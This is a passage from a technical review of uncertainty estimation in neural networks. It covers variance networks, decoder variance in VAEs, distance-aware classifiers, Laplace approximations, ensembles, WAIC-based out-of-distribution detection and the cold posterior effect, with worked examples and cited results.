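For a given error $r = y - \mu(x)$, the best variance is $\sigma^2 = r^2$. A flexible mean can fit the noisy observations so closely that the training errors are smaller than the true noise.

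Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the mean fits the training points so closely that the training errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted $\sigma$ will be 0.1, and the nominal 95% interval will be $\mu \pm 0.196$. Even if $\mu$ is exactly right for new cases, only about 15% of them will fall inside that interval. In practice coverage would be even lower, because a mean fitted to noise is also wrong for new cases.

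Estimating a spread takes at least two observations. With only one, the best guess for the mean is the observation itself, and the scatter around it is zero. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, argue that neural networks face this problem locally, because most inputs occur only once. Training in small random batches makes the problem worse. If a batch contains a point but none of its neighbours, that point can improve the estimate of the mean but provides no usable information about the variance.

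The likelihood is also unbounded. If the mean passes exactly through one observation, the second term of the loss is zero and the first falls without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, from $-2.3$ at $\sigma = 0.1$ to $-6.9$ at 0.001 and $-13.8$ at one millionth, so no best solution exists. Detlefsen and colleagues cite a proof by Mattei and Frellsen that training a VAE with a Gaussian decoder is ill-posed in the same way unless the variance has a positive lower bound. Common workarounds are to set a minimum variance or to use one variance for all outputs.

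### Experiments with variance networks

To show the problem, Detlefsen and colleagues drew 500 inputs uniformly between 0 and 10 and generated

$$y = x\sin x + 0.3\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.3\,x\,\varepsilon_2$$

with $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ standard normal. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 at $x = 0$ and about 3 at $x = 10$. A pair of networks fitted the mean almost perfectly but predicted far too little variance. Outside the training range the mean was badly wrong, and the variance did not rise to reflect it.

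The first half of this result has not held up well. Stirn and Knowles (2021), in *Variational Variance*, found that the code for this experiment omitted the factor of ½ in front of the log-variance. Without it, the loss for an error $r$ is smallest at $\sigma^2 = r^2/2$, half the correct value. Restoring the factor greatly improved the variance estimates within the training range. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, also repeated the experiment and found that the ordinary loss gave good calibration within that range. This is perhaps unsurprising, because 500 points with a one-dimensional input leave little room for overfitting.

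The failure outside the training range persisted when Stirn and Knowles tested a very similar problem on inputs from $-4$ to 14. Only two of the methods they tested consistently overestimated the variance outside that range, and both also overestimated it in parts of the range itself. The method that Detlefsen and colleagues had designed to fix extrapolation was not one of the two.

The coding slip did not affect a second experiment, in which Detlefsen and colleagues took daily maximum temperatures from more than 130 years and used the variance across years as the true uncertainty for each day. An ordinary mean-and-variance network severely underestimated this uncertainty. Their own method had the lowest average error, closely followed by an ensemble of networks and a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises automatically away from the data.

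That method combines four repairs:

- Each training batch contains groups of neighbouring points, so that it carries information about local spread. The loss then reweights each point by its chance of inclusion, to avoid favouring crowded regions.
- Training alternates between the mean and the variance and never updates both at once. With the mean held fixed, even a single observation says something about the variance.
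- The network predicts a distribution over variances instead of a single value. Averaging over it turns the Gaussian into a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails.
- The variance moves towards a preset value $\eta$ as an input gets farther from the data.

For the last repair, let $\delta$ be the distance from an input to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data. The predicted variance is

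$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \left(1-\nu(\delta)\right)\sigma^2_\theta(x) + \nu(\delta)\,\eta, \qquad \nu(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta - 6.9\gamma)/\gamma}}$$

where $\sigma^2_\theta$ is the network's own estimate and training sets $\gamma$. If the network predicts a variance of 1 and $\eta$ is 9, the result is 1.01 at $\delta = 0$, 5 at $\delta = 6.9\gamma$ and 8.99 at twice that distance. However wildly $\sigma^2_\theta$ extrapolates (short of growing exponentially), it ceases to matter.

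The combined method had the highest test likelihood on 10 of 13 standard regression datasets. In separate tests of the repairs on four of the datasets, neighbourhood batches and the distribution over variances helped most. These results show better fitting more than better extrapolation, because the test cases came from the same source as the training cases and the distance formula therefore had little effect.

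### Two kinds of overfitting

Training the mean and variance together can also make the predicted mean less accurate. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$, so points with small predicted variances affect the mean much more than the rest. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. Even after ten million updates, the network fitted part of the curve well but left the rest nearly flat. A network trained on squared error alone found the best fit in a hundred thousand updates.

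A flat line through such a wave makes errors of about 0.28. The network predicts a matching variance there, so each point in the flat stretch gets nearly 800 times less weight than a point in the well-fitted stretch ($(0.28/0.01)^2 = 784$). This low weight keeps the errors there large, which keeps the predicted variance large.

Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the usual loss, while $\beta = 1$ weights every point equally for the mean. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio of 784 falls to 28, and the network fits the whole sine wave. On a task of predicting how an object slides, the same setting cut the error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The usual loss had underweighted a group of difficult points, which were the most important because they captured the physical interactions. In a VAE trained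 on MNIST, the remedy improved the reconstructions and the likelihood, but on FashionMNIST the likelihood got worse.

Here the predicted variance is too large, and a reader would mistake it for noise in the data. A large variance may mean only that training stalled.

The usual cure for overfitting, penalising large weights, turns out to be delicate. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, varied separate penalties on the mean network, with weights $\theta$, and the variance network, with weights $\phi$:

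$$\rho\,L(\theta,\phi) + (1-\rho)\left[\gamma\|\theta\|^2 + (1-\gamma)\|\phi\|^2\right]$$

$L$ is the average negative log-likelihood, $\rho$ sets its weight relative to the penalties, and $\gamma$ sets the share of the penalty that falls on the mean. With a weak penalty on the mean, the network passes through every training point and the variance collapses. With a slightly stronger one, the mean can become a flat line, and the variance network fits all the remaining error as noise. On simulated data and four standard datasets, the fits jumped between these two states.

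Wong-Toi and colleagues reproduced the jump in a model from statistical physics that leaves out all details of the network, which suggests that the jump isn't specific to one architecture. They found good fits between the two extremes by searching only the line $\rho = 1 - \gamma$ instead of the whole grid. On data from a climate simulation, the resulting model's predicted standard deviations had a mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.29 for Seitzer's method. However, the tuning uses data from the familiar range, and the penalties don't make the variance grow outside it. If anything, their equations imply flatter predictions where inputs are rare.

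### Decoder variance in a VAE

The same applies to a VAE's decoder, which is a mean-and-variance network that takes hidden codes as input. It is trained only on the codes that the encoder produces for the training data. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, plotted the decoder variance across a two-dimensional code space and found that in regions without training codes it was sometimes high and sometimes low, with no relation to the actual error. They also informally checked public VAE implementations and found that many set the variance to 1 everywhere.

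They proposed to model the precision, which is one divided by the variance, with an RBF network:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(z)} = W v(z) + \zeta, \qquad v_k(z) = e^{-\lambda_k\|z-c_k\|^2}$$

The centres $c_k$ come from clustering the training codes, the weights $W$ are positive, and $\zeta$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Far from every centre the precision falls to $\zeta$, so the variance becomes large. With a single centre, $W = 100$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.1 at the centre, 0.74 at a distance of 2 and 10 at a distance of 4.

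To isolate the effect, Arvanitidis and colleagues trained an encoder and a mean decoder on the digits 0 and 1, froze them, and then fitted two variance functions. On held-out digits, the average log-density was $-68.25$ with a standard variance network and $-50.34$ with the RBF network. That gap of 18 natural-log units is a density ratio of about 60 million. A VAE's density also averages over codes from the empty regions, so a bad variance there distorts the density of familiar images too. The test images were all familiar digits, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would flag an unfamiliar image.

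Detlefsen and colleagues also applied their four repairs to the decoder, fitting the variance during training instead of afterwards. The test log-density rose on all four image datasets, from 1,915 to 2,018 on MNIST but only from 3,606 to 3,614 on SVHN. When Stirn and Knowles tried the method on FashionMNIST, it did much worse, with a log-density of $-1,624$ against 2,154 for an ordinary VAE. The distance formula had applied its preset variance of 10 everywhere, even to familiar images. That is a standard deviation of about 3.2 for pixels that range from 0 to 1. A formula that raises variance with distance can therefore replace overconfidence with uncertainty too large to be useful.

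These repairs respond to the distance between codes, so they can also miss a foreign image whose code falls among the familiar ones. The attacks on VAEs worked this way, by moving an altered picture's code to where the codes for images of zeros lie. The decoder variance is properly low there, so a decoder given only the code could not detect that the input is foreign. Laplacian autoencoders take a different approach and derive uncertainty from the network's weights.

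### Training where there are no data

Instead of building in a distance rule, one can invent inputs outside the data and train the confidence on them. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, do this for predicted variances. They start from the work of Stirn and Knowles, in which the network predicts a distribution $q(\lambda|x)$ over the precision $\lambda$, and a KL term keeps it close to a prior $p(\lambda)$. Segonne and colleagues add the same KL term at invented pseudo-inputs $\hat{x}$:

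$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss on the data} + \sum_{\hat{x}} D_{KL}\left(q(\lambda|\hat{x})\,\|\,p(\lambda)\right)$$

Pseudo-inputs have no observations, so the prior alone determines what the network should predict for them. The mean network is trained first and then frozen, so the extra term cannot reduce its accuracy.

Segonne and colleagues make pseudo-inputs by copying training points and moving them step by step towards lower density. In a two-dimensional example, pseudo-inputs just outside the data were enough to make the variance extrapolate correctly farther away. This would be very important if it held generally, because nobody can fill a high-dimensional space with examples. But the method needs a density estimate to find the direction of lower density. This is a problem for images, because Nalisnick and colleagues found density models that assign higher density to images of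 house numbers than to their own training data. Segonne and colleagues also warn that a bad estimate could put pseudo-inputs in useless places.

Hein and colleagues had applied a similar idea to classifiers. They trained on a mixture of real images and smoothed noise, and rewarded equal probabilities for all classes on the noise. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the variant on which the classifier is most confident and trains on that. The table gives the average confidence of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

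| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both versions keep their accuracy on familiar images and lower the confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. ACET also works on noise altered to fool the classifier. The benefit carries over surprisingly well to house numbers. But confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in different classes, is 76.4% with or without ACET, so noise is a poor substitute for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

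The theorem also applies to classifiers trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. ACET raised the factor by which one must multiply noise to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, it raised the factor from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$, which effectively solves the problem in practice.

### Hidden codes that stay too certain

The width of a VAE encoder's distribution over codes also represents uncertainty. A blank or severely blurred image gives no information about its contents, so the encoder should return the prior. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, found that standard VAEs don't do this. In a model trained on small patches of natural scenes, the width did not increase as contrast fell. In one trained on chest X-rays, it stayed low and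 nearly constant even as blur or noise made the images unrecognisable.

The simplest possible VAE shows why. Let the code $z$ have a standard normal prior, and let the decoder produce $x = az$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The exact distribution of the code given the image has variance

$$\frac{1}{1+a^2/\sigma^2}$$

The input $x$ does not appear in this formula. If $a^2/\sigma^2 = 99$, the variance is 0.01 for both a sharp photograph and a blank square. A perfect encoder would be equally certain about both, so the fault lies in what the model assumes about images. This is evidence against extrapolation as the full explanation. Nonlinear decoders are more complicated, but Catoni and colleagues found that using several samples in training and continuing to drop units at random at test time, which both leave the decoder's assumptions unchanged, failed to solve the problem.

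Their Explaining-Away VAE adds one positive hidden variable, $s$, which multiplies the decoder's output. It can account for the overall contrast of an image, leaving the other codes to describe the content. In the simple model, the variance of the code becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+s^2a^2/\sigma^2}$$

With the same numbers, it is 0.01 at $s = 1$, about 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $s = 0.01$. When $s$ is small, the code barely affects the output, so the image provides little evidence about the code, and the code's distribution returns to the prior. On the natural patches, Catoni and colleagues found that $s$ rose steadily with contrast and that uncertainty returned to the prior's level when contrast dropped below the noise. Training took 67 hours instead of 62.

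Contrast is not the only thing that affects $s$. For a linear decoder with $D$ code components, Catoni and colleagues derive

$$s^2(D + \log s) \;\propto\; \|x\|^2\cos^2(x,\hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and the cosine measures how well it matches the input in direction. The model reconstructs a foreign image badly, the cosine falls, and so does $s$. In a model trained on MNIST, uncertainty did rise for shuffled pixels and for images from other datasets, whereas the codes of a standard VAE were as certain as ever. It also rose for ambiguous digits. When the researchers blended pairs of different digits, uncertainty peaked in the middle for 44 of the 45 pairs, against 14 for the standard VAE.

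Under this formula, a foreign image with strong contrast could still get a normal value of $s$ and a confident code, at least in the linear case. Doubling an image's contrast quadruples $\|x\|^2$, which exactly cancels a halving of the cosine.

### Distance-aware classifiers, and the trouble with distance

Two well-known classifiers build in the property that Hein and colleagues asked for. Certified certain uncertainty (CCU), from Meinke and Hein, combines an ordinary classifier with two simple density models, one for the training data and a broader one for everything else. If both sources are equally likely in advance, the probability of label $y$ is

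$$p(y|x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,p_{net}(y|x) + p_{out}(x)\,\tfrac{1}{K}}{p_{in}(x) + p_{out}(x)}$$

Suppose a network with ten classes gives one label a probability of 0.99. The adjusted probability is 0.98 where the training density is a hundred times the background density, and 0.11 where it is a hundredth of the background density. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and the background density is broader, so it always dominates far enough from the data. Confidence there provably falls to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, however the network extrapolates.

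The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from Liu and colleagues, measures distance between the network's internal features instead. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. This would fail if the earlier layers mapped an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, so SNGP also limits how much those layers can distort distances. Each layer adds a correction to its input, and limiting how fast the correction changes with the input to a rate $c < 1$ guarantees that two inputs keep at least a fraction $1 - c$ of their distance through each layer. The guarantee weakens with depth, so with $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, inputs might keep only about a thousandth of their original distance.

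The main objection to all these remedies is that distance between inputs may be a poor measure of their similarity. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by 1, though a viewer would hardly notice. Replacing the stripes with a plain grey square changes each value by only 0.5, so the grey square is closer to the original in Euclidean distance than the shifted stripes are.

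Adversarial images pose the opposite problem because they are very close to familiar images. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found averaged 0.0065 per pixel value, which amounts to a distance of 0.36 in an image of 3,072 values. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 0.25 are about 14 apart. A rule that lowers confidence as pixel distance from familiar images grows would therefore barely lower it for an adversarial image.

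Researchers who use these distances acknowledge their limits. Detlefsen and colleagues caution that Euclidean distances often become unreliable in high dimensions and that their method may not suit such data, although they hope that nearest neighbours will prove more robust. Stirn and Knowles say that nearest-neighbour distances can be meaningless for natural images. Distance-based remedies are best justified in problems with a few meaningful measurements, such as temperature and pressure, where distance from the data has a clear meaning.

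A learned distance is the obvious alternative for images, but if the network learns from the training data which differences matter, its distances for unfamiliar inputs are also extrapolations. Making its features preserve distances between pixels brings back the problem with the stripes.

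## The view that uncertainty about the weights is left out

Training normally produces one setting of a network's weights, although many others would have fitted the data equally well. These settings give similar predictions on familiar inputs but can give very different ones elsewhere, and a user with only one network can't see how much the predictions differ. Bayesian researchers blame overconfidence on ignoring the other settings. They argue that a single network's predicted spread is itself an extrapolated output, and that confidence should instead be based on how much predictions differ across plausible weight settings.

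Suppose a model with two weights, $y = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, is trained on examples in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. If the outputs follow $y = 2x_1$, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly, as does any other pair that sums to 2. All of these pairs predict 2 for the input (1, 1), but the three listed predict 0, 2 and 8 for the input (1, −1). The training data don't constrain the second prediction at all, but ordinary training picks one pair of weights, so the model still gives a single number.

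A Bayesian starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each weight setting is before any data arrive. Multiplying it by the probability of the data $\mathcal{D}$ under each setting gives, after rescaling, the posterior $p(\theta|\mathcal{D})$. The prediction is then an average over all settings:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|x,\theta)\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

If weight settings with half the posterior probability give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01, the average is 0.5, even though every individual setting gives a probability near 0 or 1. This average is an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights, so nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network. Practical methods average over a few sampled settings or replace the posterior with a simpler distribution.

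### Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation

The most direct way to get several weight settings is to train several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The networks start from different random weights, and the ensemble averages their predictions. For numerical predictions, the ensemble's variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. If five networks each predict a variance of 1, the ensemble's standard deviation is 1 when their means agree and 3 when their means are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The paper presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, but many researchers now treat the networks' weights as rough samples from the posterior.

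Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and practitioners normally stop using it once training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed using it after training as well, by running the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, averaging the outputs and taking their spread as the uncertainty. They showed that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with several layers.

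The Laplace approximation also starts from an ordinary trained network. It approximates the posterior with a Gaussian that has mean $\hat\theta$, the trained weights, and covariance $H^{-1}$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training objective curves around $\hat\theta$. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 0.01 gives 10. In the two-weight example, raising both weights together quickly worsens the fit, so the variance in that direction is small. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged, so only the prior limits the variance in that direction.

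For a two-class classifier with score $f(x)$, let $v(x)$ be the variance of the score under this Gaussian. A standard approximation gives the probability of the positive class as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}}, \qquad z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v(x)}}$$

With zero variance, this equals the ordinary confidence, and a larger variance moves it closer to 50%. The variance doesn't change the sign of the score, so the classifier still picks the same labels.

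### A Gaussian over the last layer

An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its data because its scores grow in proportion to distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in the two-class case, even if it covers only the last layer. The uncertain weights multiply the same growing features as the mean weights do, so the score's standard deviation also grows in proportion to distance. Far enough out, $z$ therefore settles at a constant. If the last-layer weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the limiting value of $|z|$ is at most

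$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{min}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\lambda_{min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance in any direction. The limit keeps confidence below 1 but may leave it well above chance. If the score's standard deviation is half its mean, confidence approaches 96%. It approaches 54% only when the standard deviation is ten times the mean.

To test this, the researchers took the two most easily confused classes from each of several image datasets and multiplied random noise images by 100. For the CIFAR-10 pair, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, while temperature scaling left it at 97.6%. Confidence on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

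The proof covers only two classes, and the experiments with more classes were less consistent. The table gives average confidence, in per cent, for ten-class classifiers. The all-layer version uses a Kronecker factorisation, a compressed form of $H$.

| Trained on | Test images | Ordinary | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.2 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
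| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 62.5 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 61.8 |

The last-layer method failed completely on amplified noise for MNIST. It lowered confidence on house numbers by about 17 points, but also lowered confidence on familiar images, so the AUROC for telling them apart rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. The noise results also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's variance partly by rewarding low confidence on random noise, then tested on amplified noise.

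Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, then lowered the limit to chance. They attributed the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units, which makes the variance grow only with the square of distance. Adding a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units makes the variance grow with the cube, so $z$ shrinks to zero and all classes become equally probable. Suppose the score is $2\delta$ at distance $\delta$, with variance $\delta^2$. Confidence is 96% at $\delta = 100$ and stays at 96% as $\delta$ increases. If the extension adds $0.01\delta^3$ to the variance, confidence is 91% at $\delta = 100$ and 58% at $\delta = 10{,}000$.

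The extension can be applied to an already Bayesian network without retraining, and it barely affects predictions near the data. But the added variance depends only on an input's distance from the centre of the data, so the extension is a distance rule like those in the previous section. It would add little variance for an unfamiliar photograph with ordinary pixel values. A further version also adds the process to the network's internal features, which improves uncertainty estimates closer to the data.

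### Autoencoders with uncertain weights

A VAE predicts its decoder variance with a network, so the same argument applies to it. Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, trained a VAE with two-dimensional codes on MNIST and mapped the predicted variance. It was high along the edges of digits, where reconstructions often go wrong, but smallest far from the training codes. Even the training objective would favour a large variance there, because it would spread the density from those codes more widely and so give the training images slightly more density.

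Miani and colleagues then trained an ordinary autoencoder, which has no predicted variance, and applied the Laplace approximation to its weights after training. The spread of the reconstructions now grew with distance from the training codes, as it should. But the spread had little to do with the content of the images and was poorly calibrated on familiar images.

Their Laplacian autoencoder therefore learns the weight distribution during training. At each step it samples an encoder and a decoder, reconstructs some training images and adjusts the mean weights to reduce the error. It then updates the curvature matrix as

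$$H_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)H_t + J^{T}J$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the weights and $\alpha$ controls how fast old curvature fades. After training, one passes an image through many sampled encoder–decoder pairs and measures the spread of both the codes and the reconstructed pixels. The resulting variance grew away from the data and still followed the edges of the digits. Sampling encoders might also expose a foreign image whose code happens to fall among familiar ones, because different encoders may place it in different spots.

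### Disagreement about density

Density models could benefit from the same idea. Averaging the densities of five Glow models didn't help Nalisnick and colleagues, but the models in such an ensemble may still assign different densities to the same input.

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used that disagreement as a penalty. Their score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), is the average log-density across models minus its variance:

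$$WAIC(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Suppose a familiar image has an average log-density of −100 with a standard deviation of 1, and a foreign image has an average of −90 with a standard deviation of 5. The foreign image ranks higher on density alone, but its WAIC score is −115, compared with −101 for the familiar image.

WAIC raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 7.5% to 100% with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, and for detecting MNIST digits from 42.3% to 76.6% with five VAEs trained on FashionMNIST. It also detected every image that the researchers had altered to have a high density, while density alone detected almost none. On credit card fraud, it made practically no difference (94.7% against 94.6%).

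Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC rejected images of house numbers. When they fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different subsets of the same sample, WAIC, like density, was highest at the centre. Glow maps house numbers closer to the centre of its noise distribution than CIFAR-10 images, so WAIC should have accepted the house numbers. It rejected them because their distance from the centre varied more from one trained model to another.

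The result has not carried over well to other models. In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) computed WAIC from five VAEs and got an AUROC of 54.1% for MNIST digits against FashionMNIST. For models trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC was 29.3%, which is worse than guessing. These tests used VAEs, so they don't contradict the Glow result, but they suggest that how well WAIC works depends heavily on the model. Choi and colleagues also had to change the weight of the KL term before their FashionMNIST VAEs worked.

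Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato dropped the average density and kept only the disagreement. Their Bayesian VAE samples decoder weights with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which follows noisy gradients so that it visits weight settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. They save one setting after each pass through the data. Each saved model $m$ gets a weight $w_m$, its density for the input divided by the sum over all models, and the score is

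$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}$$

With five models, the score is 5 if they all assign the input the same density and close to 1 if one assigns it a much higher density than the others do. A low score flags the input as out-of-distribution.

A version that also samples the encoder scored 92.1% at separating FashionMNIST from MNIST and 81.4% at separating SVHN from CIFAR-10, compared with 55.7% and 57.4% for plain density. When the out-of-distribution images were two types of clothing withheld from FashionMNIST, the best version scored only 69.3%. Disagreement is therefore much better at detecting an entirely different dataset than at detecting a new class of similar images.

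In *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, Glazunov and Zarras (2022) compared three ways of sampling the decoder weights, drawing 200 models with each. Besides SGHMC, they used Bayes by Backprop, which learns a separate Gaussian for every weight, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. They added two scores of their own, the entropy of the weights $w_m$ and the standard deviation of the log-densities. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

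| Score | FashionMNIST vs MNIST, SGHMC | FashionMNIST vs MNIST, SWAG | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, SGHMC | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average density | 40.4 | 25.1 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| WAIC | 55.8 | 19.9 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| Disagreement score $D$ | 95.3 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 73.3 |
| Entropy | 97.3 | 82.5 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Standard deviation | 99.6 | 19.9 | 92.5 | 71.3 |

The standard deviation probably does best with SGHMC because, unlike $D$, it doesn't saturate. A gap of 10 between two log-densities already makes one density 22,000 times the other, so $D$ is near 1 whether the gap is 10 or 100. Glazunov and Zarras attribute WAIC's weakness to its first term, the average density, which varies so much between images that it obscures the disagreement between models.

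With SGHMC, the standard deviation also worked with the datasets swapped, reaching 94.7% for models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, whereas plain density tends to work in only one direction. But the score depends on good posterior samples. With SWAG, which needs the least computation of the three methods, it reached only 19.9% on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

### The cost of extra networks and the choice of prior

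Bayesian methods require a lot of computation. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and Glazunov and Zarras found that Bayes by Backprop could take five times as long as ordinary VAE training. The Laplace approximation avoids retraining, but a full curvature matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries. Restricting the approximation to the last layer greatly reduces the computation. In the experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary classifier, 1.7 seconds with the last-layer method and 151 seconds with the all-layer version in the table above.

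The data can't determine how large the disagreement should be where there are no data. In the two-weight example, the training examples fix the sum of the weights, but the spread of their difference comes entirely from the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation therefore doubles the uncertainty for the input (1, −1) but hardly changes it for (1, 1). Researchers usually choose the prior variance by its likelihood on held-out familiar data, which gives little information about unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images for this reason. Uncertainty deduced from the weights is better founded than an arbitrary extrapolation, but its size still depends on a human choice.

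Ensembles have no explicit prior, but their random starting weights play a similar role. If gradient descent trains the two-weight model, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them, which is the model's output for the input (1, −1), never changes. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, all members' outputs for that input will be within a few hundredths of each other, although the data don't constrain the answer, and adding members wouldn't help. Deep networks are less predictable, but members that share an architecture, a training set and a training method can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

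### Cold posteriors

If disagreement under the posterior is the right measure of uncertainty, a more accurate posterior ought to give better predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it often doesn't. They sampled weights from a "tempered" posterior,

$$p_T(\theta|\mathcal{D}) \propto \left[p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)\right]^{1/T}$$

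where $T = 1$ is the true posterior and a lower temperature concentrates probability on the best-fitting weights. At $T = 0.1$, the formula counts every training example ten times.

For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the true posterior predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training, and temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy, likelihood and calibration. For a classifier of film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. This cold posterior effect casts doubt on the claim that Bayes' rule gives the right amount of disagreement among sampled networks. Averaging can still help, since samples at $T = 0.0001$ beat the single image network.

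Wenzel and colleagues developed diagnostics for poor sampling, an obvious possible cause, and concluded that their sampler was accurate. When they generated artificial data from a network drawn from the prior, $T = 1$ worked best. Bayes' rule therefore worked when its assumptions held, which suggests that the real experiments violated one of them.

Later work offers several possible explanations for the cold posterior effect. Benchmark builders often discard ambiguous images, so each label may be stronger evidence than it counts for in the model. Training on flipped and shifted copies of images also distorts how much evidence each example provides, and the usual Gaussian prior may be a bad one. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation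 explains only part of the effect, and that priors adapted to the data seem to weaken it in small models, though it increases in larger ones. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that wrong assumptions produce the effect only if the posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it could.

These replies explain fairly well why cooling helps on familiar data, but they don't show that it is safe on unfamiliar data. Cooling a Gaussian posterior to $T = 0.1$ cuts its variance tenfold in every direction. In the two-weight example, that includes the difference between the weights, about which the data provide no evidence.

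### When the approximation ignores correlations

Many variational methods, including Bayes by Backprop, use a mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Researchers have long believed that this makes models overconfident. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is only partly true for linear regression, where the approximation can also make predictions too uncertain.

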